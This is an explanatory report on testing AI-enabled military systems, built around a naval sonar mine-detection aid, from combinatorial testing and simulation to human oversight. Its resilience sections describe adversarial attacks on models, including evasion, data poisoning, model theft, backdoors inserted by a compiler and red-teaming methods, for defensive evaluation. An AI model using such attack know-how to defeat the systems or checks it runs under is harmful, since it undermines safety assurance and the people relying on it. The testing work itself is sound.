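For ordinary software, testing all pairs of factors is a sensible place to start. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. A two-factor failure might occur only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, for example. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that researchers have found no failures that needed more than six factors. But NIST warns that testing all pairs is not enough. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning, notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures come from only a few interacting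 factors.

### What a published test found

The Pentagon's manuals on operational testing and simulation contain procedures but no results. A civil study by Wan and Wang shows what pairwise testing can miss in an AI model. They took 1,500 questions about images and altered each image in five ways, such as blur or noise, and each question's wording in five ways, such as typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 400 joint conditions per question. They ran all 400 on four models, so they could check what any smaller test would have missed.

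For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, the test used only questions that the model answered correctly both unaltered and under all 40 single alterations. The models still failed between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination of alterations. In one case, slight blur and a few misread letters were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from black to brown. Fewer than 0.6% of the runs with combined alterations failed, so the average score would have looked excellent.

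They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 conditions:

| How the 25 conditions were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Pairwise design | 53–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers ran the same inputs again, so random error doesn't explain them. Little can be inferred about sonar from the percentages, because the factors and the model are different. But the comparison suggests that the navy should add runs to the pairwise design, starting with the conditions in which earlier aids or rival bidders' aids failed.

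A test designed for coverage also can't check a supplier's average, because it over-represents rare conditions. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compared test sets covering two-, three- and four-way combinations and found that none reproduced the developer's quality figures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises existing coverage methods for ignoring that AI draws statistical inferences, and proposes describing the operating conditions with probabilities. The navy can do a simple version of this if it weights the recall in each condition by how often its ships meet that condition.

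### From the model alone to a live trial

The navy should not start with 231 mines at sea. The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 describes tests that begin with the model alone and become steadily more realistic. For the sonar aid, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the navy tests | What it can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | The model alone, on recordings hidden from the supplier | Whether recall is good enough to justify further tests | Whether the aid works with the ship's equipment |
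| Integrated system test | The aid connected to the ship's sonar, computer and display | Delays, faulty connections and unexpected interactions | How it performs in conditions absent from the recordings |
| Simulation | The aid's real software on artificial sonar data | How it behaves in rare or dangerous conditions | Whether the artificial sea is realistic enough |
| Live trial | The complete aid on a ship that sails past dummy mines | Recall and false alarms at sea | How it performs in waters unlike the trial area |

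The stages overlap in practice. The guidebook recommends adding the model to the larger system gradually, first in a purely digital simulation, then with some real hardware, then in a prototype, and finally in equipment close to the production version. If a problem comes from the model, engineers may have to retrain it and repeat earlier stages. The guidebook warns that this conflicts with keeping the rest of the project moving.

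A model that performs well on its own can fail once it is part of a system. DoD requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware. Suppose the aid marks a mine at 220 metres on the supplier's server, but takes ten seconds longer on the ship's computer. At 5 knots the ship moves 26 metres in that time, so the mark appears at 194 metres. The contract requires at least 204 metres, so the detection counts as a miss.

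The guidebook also calls for separate tests of average and worst-case performance. A designed experiment, such as the eleven runs, can estimate the average. To find the worst case, testers use each result to choose the next test, moving towards conditions in which the aid performs poorly. They can't include these results in the recall calculation, because they chose the tests to find failures.

The February 2025 guidebook is a first edition. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced plans for a second, with more on generative AI and reinforcement learning, and asked people who run tests for their "view from the range". The Department of Defense (2025) has since issued a companion guidebook for autonomous systems, which would become relevant if the supplier enabled the aid to stop the ship.

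### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulator can run thousands of cases in a night, including storms too dangerous for a crew to lay mines in. Its results are evidence of how the aid performs at sea only if the simulated sea affects the aid as the real one does. This is harder to ensure for AI than for conventional software, because a model may react to details that people consider irrelevant, such as a faint regular pattern in the artificial noise.

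The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains the American rules for simulations used in operational tests. The organisation that will use the results must accept the simulation for a particular purpose, normally before the runs that count. The main conditions are:

- The test organisation sets the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it can tolerate.
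- Testers compare simulated results with live results from matching conditions, over as much of the operating envelope as possible.
- They do not validate the simulation with data that its makers used to build it.
- They calculate in advance how much live data the comparison needs.
- They report the simulation's assumptions, its limits and the uncertainty in its results.

Suppose the simulator predicts a recall of 0.95 on sand and 0.94 on rock, while live trials give 0.94 and 0.78. The simulator may be good enough for sand, but the navy should not use it to accept the aid for rock. More simulated runs would not help, because they reduce random error but leave the simulator's own error unchanged.

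The comparison also needs a lot of live data. If the simulator predicts 0.95 and the true figure at sea is 0.90, the navy needs roughly 170 live trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulation therefore can't replace most of the sea trials unless the navy already has suitable data from earlier trials.

Where there are no live data, the manual allows testers to extrapolate in some cases from physical laws or other well-established knowledge. For example, the physics of sound may justify extending a simulation of sonar echoes from 40 metres to 50. The navy would still need to run the actual software on the simulated echoes, because the physics doesn't show how the aid's model will react to them.

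American officials disagree somewhat about how much simulation can do now. The guidebook quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as calling for testers to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then check the extreme ones in the real world. But the Pentagon's AI office, whose test framework the guidebook summarises, considers simulations not yet ready for testing AI under mission conditions. Jordan and Sparrow say simulation can replace some open-air tests and help to plan others, but may not be practical for the machine-learning model itself. The navy can use a simulator now to look for weaknesses and choose live runs, since a false lead wastes only some time at sea. It needs much stronger evidence before it counts simulated detections towards the pass mark.

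### Common mistakes

A project team can spoil a sound test by changing the rules after seeing results. Suppose it plans to lay 29 mines and allow no misses. The aid misses one, so the team extends the test to 46 mines with one miss allowed, and after a second miss, to 61 with two allowed. Each test would have been valid if the team had chosen it in advance, but extending the test this way raises a borderline aid's chance of passing from 5% to 9%. If the supplier may instead repeat the 29-mine test up to five times, the chance is 21%. The contract should limit the number of attempts and state when a test ends.

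The guidebook warns that fixing criteria too early can interfere with the repeated cycles of development and testing that machine learning needs. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends revising measures as a project proceeds, because good technical scores may not lead to good performance in operations. The navy can follow this advice during developmental tests, then fix the measures and pass marks before the acceptance test starts.

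Whether the aid passes can also depend on how its results are averaged. Suppose its recall is 0.98 on mud, 0.96 on sand and 0.70 on rock. If 20% of the navy's routes run over mud, 70% over sand and 10% over rock, the weighted average is 0.94 and the aid passes. If all three seabeds count equally, the average is 0.88 and it fails. A supplier that could choose the weighting after the test would choose the first. A captain cannot learn from either average that the aid misses three in ten mines on rock, so the test report has to give the result for each seabed.

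Finally, the test conditions may not resemble those where the navy will use the aid. According to the guidebook, a poor model can appear effective if both the training data and the test data are unrealistic. Suppose the supplier trained the aid in cold northern waters and the navy tested it there, but the ships then go to a warm gulf with coral on the seabed. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which mines the ship met in the north, not for the move to different waters, however many mines the navy laid.

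DoD asks testers to measure how similar the test data are to the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features that occur in operations. The guidebook cautions that test data can be too similar to the training data or too different. Nearly identical data show little about new conditions, and if the two sets have almost nothing in common, the aid may fail without the testers learning anything useful about its mission. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), an Acquisition Innovation Research Center report for the Pentagon's operational test office, includes a tool for this kind of analysis, the Coverage of Data Explorer.

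The guidebook also says that testers generally lack good measures of how well data match the operating environment, so they have to rely partly on expert judgement. The navy could ask officers who have served in the gulf to review the test conditions, and it could send a survey ship to record the seabed. If it can't lay mines there before the deployment, it should limit the aid's approved use to waters like those in the trial.

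## Testing resilience to attack, damage and changed conditions

Suppose the sonar aid passes its sea trials. The navy now knows how well it finds mines with a working sonar and no enemy. In a war, an enemy may jam the sonar or disguise the mines, and equipment will break without any enemy's help. The navy wants evidence about those conditions that it can check for itself, but suppliers use the word "verified" for three quite different kinds of evidence:

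| Evidence | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | No disturbance of a stated kind and size can change the output for a given input | The enemy stays within the stated limits, and the ship runs the model described in the proof |
| Statistical bound from sampled trials | The failure rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence level | Trials are independent, and future conditions resemble those sampled |
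| Reproducible red-team result | A particular attack works, this often, on this version of the system | The test team had access, skills and equipment similar to the enemy's |

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system as an enemy would, with the owner's permission. Its result is reproducible if a second team can follow the first team's record and get the same outcome. A contract that requires "verified resilience" should specify the kind of evidence needed. Otherwise, a supplier could offer proof that the system tolerates tiny changes to pixels when the buyer needs evidence that it withstands jamming.

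### What to test

The American manual for operational testers requires survivability testing of AI systems to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". DoD defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used for training, validation or testing, and evasion as deceiving a system so that it gives wrong results. Its glossary describes interrogation and extraction as ordinary uses of AI, namely asking a system for information and retrieving information from data. Security researchers use "extraction" to mean stealing a model or its training data, often by sending the model many queries. A contract should use that meaning, or a supplier could claim to have tested extraction without testing for theft.

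Attacks are only some of the disturbances that matter. For the sonar aid, the navy might test seven:

| Disturbance | Example | Result the navy could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural change | A storm fills the water with silt and air bubbles | Recall falls slightly, and the aid warns when conditions leave its operating envelope |
| Sensor loss | A third of the sonar's receivers fail | The aid shows which part of the seabed it can no longer search |
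| Jamming | Enemy noise drowns out weak echoes | The aid warns the operator, and the ship slows down |
| Lost communications | The ship loses its link to headquarters | The aid keeps working and stores its marks until the link returns |
| Corrupted data | Someone alters images intended for retraining | Checks find the altered images before anyone trains on them |
| Deceptive inputs | Decoys resemble mines, or mines resemble rocks | False alarms stay manageable, and operators find enough of the disguised mines |
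| Theft of the model | An enemy obtains a copy of the aid | The navy learns of the theft and can replace the model |

An enemy who steals a copy of the aid can practise against it in private, even though the theft does not lower recall on the day it happens. The navy therefore has to measure how much an outsider can learn from the aid and how quickly the crew or the aid's suppliers would notice.

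Most of these disturbances don't alter the model itself. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a Pentagon research programme on attacking military AI, said testers had concentrated too much on the model and should also examine the surroundings, sensors, data links and development process. The navy should also test some disturbances together, since an enemy may well choose to jam the sonar during a storm.

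### How a computer proves something about a network

*Formal verification* proves that a network has a certain property for every input in a specified region, even if the region contains too many inputs to test one by one.

The property has to be mathematically precise, but nobody has a formula for what a mine looks like. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who could write down correct behaviour exactly would probably not need a neural network. Researchers therefore usually prove a more modest property called *local robustness*, which means that no change to one given image, up to a stated size, alters the network's answer. An image with such a proof has *certified robustness* for changes of that size.

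A toy network shows how a computer can find the proof. It is adapted from an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The network reads two pixels, and an enemy can change them by p and q, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a = p + q and b = p − q. The second computes a score of 3.5 + a + b, and the network marks a mine if the score is above zero. The computer must determine whether the enemy can remove the mark.

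1. *Work out the range of each number.* Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so the score seems to lie between −0.5 and 7.5. That range includes negative scores, so the answer is still unknown.
2. *Keep track of how the numbers depend on each other.* When a and b are added, q cancels out and leaves 2p. The score is really 3.5 + 2p, which lies between 1.5 and 5.5. The enemy cannot remove the mark.
3. *Split the region if the answer is still unknown.* Suppose the computer had only the simple method from step 1. It could treat negative and positive values of q separately. In each half the lowest possible score comes out as 0.5, which also proves that the mark stays.

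Step 1 failed because it let a and b both equal −2, which no values of p and q can produce. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

Real networks are harder to check because many of their neurons pass on positive numbers but output zero for negative ones. If the computer can't determine which case applies to a neuron, it encloses both between straight lines or splits the problem in two. Splitting on thirty undecided neurons could produce more than a billion pieces (2³⁰). *Incomplete* methods avoid most of this work but may return "unknown". *Complete* methods continue until they find a proof or a counterexample (an allowed change that alters the answer), or run out of time.

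### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. Eleven teams entered thirteen programs in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The smallest well-known task uses networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, and the disturbances to its input range from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

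A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a computer can verify it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, put the practical limit at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which verifiers run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. But *Veriphi* (2026) describes a verifier applied to a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo for Airbus transport aircraft. It proved 4 of 10 sampled problems robust to 5% changes in their data, in an average of 2.6 seconds each, and gave no guarantee for the other six.

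The size and kind of disturbance matter at least as much. One of the competition's tasks involves a moving camera, which is close to what testing a drone or ship would require, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses an object detector, the type of model most like the sonar aid. To make the detector verifiable, the contributors replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The property being verified is also weak, since it requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identify the object.

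Verifiers often run out of time on harder proofs. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The competition's best verifier had 1,000 seconds per task and failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks (5%), including 14% of the tasks for one classifier. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's stored parameters between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on some networks without changing the bounds. Splitting the calculations as well saved more memory but made the bounds on deeper networks much looser.

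Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner made one such error and solved 3,164 tasks, while another program made 94 errors. One set of tasks contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, to catch programs that wrongly report a proof. A navy that relies on a proof should repeat it with a second, independently written verifier.

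A correct proof may still not apply to the software on the ship. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers that account for rounding and found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at their upper limit. The survey on backdoors adds that the compiler, which converts the model into a form the ship's computer can run, could be malicious and insert a flaw after the proof. The navy should therefore run some of the verified images on the ship's own computer and compare the outputs.

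### Certificates for larger models

Two other methods can certify larger models. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an image many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. A theorem then gives a radius within which no change to the original image can alter that answer. For a model that chooses between "mine" and "no mine", the formula is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

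where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.90, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The radius measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel, where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Within a radius of 0.32, an enemy could change one pixel by about a third of its range, or 10,000 pixels by 0.0032 each, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. A certificate with this radius would cover faint noise but not a net draped over a mine.

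Smoothing works with almost any type of model, but it is slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the number of noisy copies at tens or hundreds of thousands for each input. If the sonar aid needs ten milliseconds per image, 10,000 copies take 100 seconds on one processor, and the ship may reach the mine before the result is ready. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times as fast. The paper's results for earlier methods also show that the developer has to train the model on noisy images. Without that training, certified accuracy on a ten-class task was about 10%, no better than guessing. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so it is lost if the ship runs the model just once on each image to save time.

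The other method is to design each layer of the network so that a change in its input can't produce a larger change in its output. If the score for an image is 0.3 above the point where the answer would change, no disturbance smaller than 0.3 can change the answer. The method needs no random samples, but until recently it worked poorly on large models. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended it to models with one to two billion parameters.

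*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and has a certificate for:

| Source | Images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Small photos, 10 classes | 2 of 255 steps in every pixel value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues | Small photos, 10 classes | 8 of 255 steps in every pixel value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
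| Ladner and colleagues | Small photos, 200 classes | 1 of 255 steps in every pixel value | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Photos, 1,000 classes | Total change of 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Photos, 1,000 classes | Total change of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They do show that models trained to withstand larger changes get fewer unaltered images right. A navy that required a large certified radius might therefore have to accept an aid that finds fewer mines in normal conditions.

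### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer will stay the same, even if the answer is wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a researcher at Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a model that always answers with the same class. All of its answers would have certificates, including the wrong ones. An image that an enemy has already altered can also have a certificate. If the sonar aid mistakes a disguised mine for a rock, the certificate may only prove that it will keep making that mistake.

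Cullen and colleagues also note that standard certificates do not cover rotated or shifted images, hidden flaws planted during training, or theft of the model. They argue that users who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop other protections. An enemy who can see the certificates also learns which areas to skip when searching for a successful attack, so the navy should keep them secret.

The navy should report certified recall alongside recall for its mine-detection aid. Suppose the aid finds the mine in 372 of 400 test images, and 260 of those detections are certified against faint noise. Recall is 0.93 and certified recall is 0.65. An enemy who can only add faint noise can't make the aid miss the mine in those 260 images, but might make it miss the mine in any of the other 112. Both figures describe only these 400 images, so the navy still needs the statistical bound from its acceptance tests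 to draw conclusions about images from the next patrol.

Certificates are most useful for small networks with few inputs and clear rules, such as one that controls a ship's speed. For a large model that analyses images, they provide useful evidence of how it handles faint noise, but little evidence of how it would handle most of what an enemy might do.

### Why random trials do not cover a clever enemy

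If the aid withstands 300 random disturbances, the 3/n rule from the acceptance tests puts its failure rate below about 1%. This is good evidence of its resilience to storms and faulty cables, because nobody chooses when they happen.

An enemy can choose which disturbance to use. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 fools the aid. The 300 random trials have a 97% chance of missing the weakness. But an enemy with a stolen copy of the aid could try 30,000 disturbances in private, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and then use it on every mine. The failure rate could then be close to 100% in war, compared with 0.01% under random disturbances, even if the testers calculated correctly, because their trials measured only how common the weakness was.

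Running more random trials is a slow way to find a model's weaknesses. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a paper on verifying language models, notes that a verifier that can query a model but not see inside it may, in the worst case, have to try every possible input before it can guarantee anything. Testers do better if they can look inside the model and search for its weaknesses, as a capable enemy would.

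Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but its certificate covers the worst case. The samples estimate how often the model gives each answer for noisy copies of one image. Unlike ordinary trials, the method has a theorem that limits how much any small change to that image could shift those frequencies.

### Measuring the fall and the recovery

A resilience test has to follow the aid from the start of a disturbance until the aid works normally again. Suppose the navy's red team jams the sonar for 20 minutes. Recall falls from 0.93 to 0.60 and stays there until the jamming stops. The aid then takes 40 minutes to readjust to the quieter water, and recall rises steadily back to 0.93.

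The average recall over the hour combines the two periods. During the recovery it averages 0.765, halfway between 0.60 and 0.93, so the calculation is

(20 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.765) / 60 = 0.71

and 0.71 / 0.93 is 76%. The aid kept about three quarters of its normal performance over the hour. If the ship passed 20 mines at regular intervals, the aid would miss about six of them instead of one or two.

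This single figure is useful for comparing two aids under the same attack, but it can mislead. Over two hours, the same incident gives an average of 0.82, or 88% of normal, so the contract has to specify the measurement period. Very different failures can have the same average. An aid that detected nothing for 14 minutes and then recovered at once would also score 0.71. The crew would probably prefer that aid, if it warned them, because at 5 knots they would have to search only about 2 kilometres of seabed again. The jammed aid is below the required recall of 0.90 for 56 minutes, during which the ship covers almost 9 kilometres.

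The navy therefore sets a pass mark for each stage:

| Stage | Measure | Pass mark for jamming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Recall during the attack, as a share of normal | At least 75% | 65% |
| Notice | Time from the start of the attack to a warning | At most 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Fall back | Time from the warning until the ship has slowed and the operator is searching by eye | At most 1 minute | 50 seconds |
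| Recover | Time from the end of the attack until recall reaches 0.90 | At most 5 minutes | 36 minutes |

The aid fails three of the four. The late warning may be the worst failure, because for four minutes, or about 600 metres, the crew trusted an aid that was missing four mines in ten. A better jamming detector might give an earlier warning without any change to the model. The slow recovery might also be fixable if the operator can restart the aid once the noise stops.

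The safe fallback should have its own test, because it has to work when other parts of the system have failed. DoD expects testers to support automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The European Defence Agency recommends moving towards more "runtime assurance", meaning checks that run while a system is in use. But a fallback can depend on the same parts as the system it replaces. If jamming ruins the sonar picture for the aid, it may also ruin it for the operator, and the only safe choice may be to stop the ship.

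One run can't produce reliable figures, because in 20 minutes the ship covers 3 kilometres and may pass only a handful of mines. Even with 100 mines, a measured recall of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. Testers can replay recorded sonar data with recorded jamming noise, starting the noise at many different points, and then check the result with a few live runs.

### What DARPA's programmes have tested

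The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on attacks against AI. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. At the launch, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. GARD funded theory, algorithms and testing methods for broader defences. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams in what Intel (2020) described as a four-year effort.

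GARD's public results are mainly tools, including Armory, a virtual testbed on which researchers can run the same attack against different defences, alter the scenario and repeat the run. According to DARPA (2021), Armory draws on a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks (inference means working out private facts about the training data). ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that GARD also used a public set of images of physical patches made to deceive detectors. Laboratories that use the same testbed and images can reproduce each other's tests and check each other's claims.

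GARD later passed defensive technology to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, but it remained unclear how well military systems withstand attack. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, called techniques for defending already trained models "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. DARPA's web page for its next programme, *SABER*, states that researchers have mostly tested attacks under well-controlled conditions and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

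DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme to build a model red team for AI. After four months of preparation, the team attacks self-driving ground vehicles for nine months and then autonomous drones for another nine. It may combine physical tricks, attacks on the AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, and military operators take part. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

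The programme scores the red team with a formula, which Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented to bidders:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled for comparison, and the three weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the targets for the later ones are improvements of 10%, 20% and 40% over it.

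Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres per hour, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the red team then halved the time and cost of the attack without slowing the vehicle further, R would rise by more than 40%, to about 2.9. The higher score makes sense if the aim is a better red team, since cheap and quick attacks are more dangerous. But a buyer who wants to know how the vehicle performs should ask for P, T and C separately. For the drones, the briefing pairs the rate of successful missions with the rate of failed ones. Taken literally, that would lower the team's score when its attacks worked better, so P should use the success rate both times.

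DARPA has published SABER's design and targets but does not appear to have published results. A navy can already copy parts of the design, such as attacking the whole system, involving real operators and repeating the experiment as the red team improves. When it compares two suppliers, it should keep the red team, budget and time the same. Otherwise, the supplier tested last will face the most practised attackers.

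### Whether a red team can show that a system is safe

Critics rightly object that a red team can show flaws but never their absence, since a system that withstands one team may fail against a better one. The history of the field supports them. Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers defended models against simple attacks, others devised stronger attacks, and later attacks also defeated the new defences that followed.

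A failed attack is still evidence if the report states how hard the team tried. "The red team found no serious weakness" is nearly useless on its own, because the team may have had only one afternoon. It would be more useful to report that six specialists with a copy of the sonar aid and eight weeks to prepare could not push recall below 0.75 with any of the agreed classes of attack. The navy can then judge whether its enemy is likely to have more people, more time or better access.

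The navy can also test the red team. Suppose an engineer secretly plants ten flaws in a copy of the aid, and the team finds eight of them along with twelve real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team found about 80% of them, and about three probably remain. Real flaws may well be harder to find, in which case there are probably more than three left. If the team found only two of the ten planted flaws, a clean report from it on the next system would be weak evidence that the system is sound.

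Testers can combine certificates and attacks to estimate how well a model handles small changes to an image. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the model's accuracy under the worst allowed change, and accuracy under the best known attack is an upper limit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared the two for software that detects intruders on computer networks. Measured robustness was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points, partly because the two figures counted different sets of cases. If the navy measured certified recall of 0.65 and recall under attack of 0.85 on the same images, the true worst-case recall would lie between the two. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow the range.

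No such range exists for decoys, disguised mines or attacks that nobody has thought of. The navy has to rely on protection against those that does not depend on recognising the attack, such as the second ship that surveys the channel afterwards. The red team should attack that arrangement too, because a decoy that deceives the aid on one ship may deceive the same aid on the other.

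## Testing whether people can oversee the system

The navy accepted a sonar aid that misses one mine in ten, because an operator keeps watching the raw picture. The fallback under jamming is for the ship to slow while an operator searches by eye. No trial has yet shown that operators do either task well after weeks of working with an aid that is usually right.

### What American policy asks of people

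The best-known rule on human judgment in military AI is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

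The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so the sonar aid and the brigade's vehicle detector fall outside it, even though a false mark from the detector could lead to an air strike. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a weapon programme must pass two levels of review, the first before it leaves the research stage.

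The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is only loosely true, because the directive's definition of autonomous weapons covers those that, once someone has switched them on, select and attack targets without further input. That person may have had no part in choosing the target.

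The directive is being revised. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update, due by early September according to NOTUS. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version as of early December, so a contract that relies on the directive should cite the January 2023 version by date.

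Congress may settle part of the matter by law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill tries to supply one. Under the draft, a system must:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include ways to intervene or end its operation
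- have a fail-safe mechanism for manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

NOTUS nevertheless reports that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the list specifies what the equipment must offer but not how well a person must use it. A weapon could meet all five requirements even if its operator never notices an error. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text of the whole bill on 8 December 2026. Negotiators can change or drop a committee's provisions, so a project team should check that text before relying on the June draft.

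### The manual's list for people and machines

The Pentagon's manual for operational testers, DoDM 5000.101, comes closer to a test plan. It applies to AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons, so an American version of the sonar aid would fall under it. The manual lists eight things to evaluate when people and AI work together, but leaves the tests to the testers. For the sonar aid they might be:

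| What DoD wants testers to evaluate | A possible test of the sonar aid |
|---|---|
| The tasks of the system and its users, and what might prevent success | Observers record who searches which part of the picture during a watch |
| Usability | New operators try to open the image behind a mark without help |
| Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | Testers log every mark, its delay and the number of marks waiting |
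| Whether users can predict and interpret the system, including outside its envelope | Operators say in advance whether the aid will mark a given mine |
| Confidence between the user and the system | Testers compare how often operators accept correct and false marks |
| Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | Testers plant errors and time the response |
| Instructions and resources for users | A crew tries to clear a fault with only the handbook |
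| How well people and machine work as a team | Testers compare the operator alone, the aid alone and both together |

Two of these items need tighter wording in a contract. One is workload. The manual calls elsewhere for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but it describes workload as how much work the *system* can handle. A supplier could meet that description with a fast computer even if the operator fell behind. The navy should specify how many marks per hour one person can check properly.

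"Confidence" is also a poor test criterion, since an operator who trusts every mark will be confident too. A British training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems*, produced with the defence ministry's research laboratory, summarises two kinds of trust distinguished by the ethicists Heather Roff and David Danks. The first is based on predictability and comes from consistent behaviour. The second, which they call interpersonal, depends on understanding a system's underlying values and dispositions, and they argue that it is necessary for weapons that adapt to a changing battlefield. The sonar aid does not change between updates, so its operators mainly need the first kind. They have to learn where the aid tends to fail, and relearn this after each retraining.

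Testers can measure that knowledge by showing operators sonar pictures and asking whether the aid will find the mine in each. The pictures need careful selection because the aid finds 90% of mines. On an ordinary sample, an operator who knows nothing about its weaknesses would score about 90% by always predicting success. On a sample with equal numbers of finds and misses, the same operator would score 50%.

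Some systems are too complex for users to predict in detail. The European Defence Agency gives the case of collision-avoidance software that may not be able to show a drone's operator the whole manoeuvre in advance. The operator has to judge from performance measures whether the drone will stay safe. A fair test would check whether operators can make that judgment, not whether they can predict the exact path.

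### Whether meaningful human control can be measured

Many governments and campaigners say people should keep *meaningful human control* when machines take part in the use of force. This means people have enough time, understanding of the system and power over it for its effects to reflect their decisions. No single definition is in force, and countries word the idea differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the British ministry's "meaningful human control".

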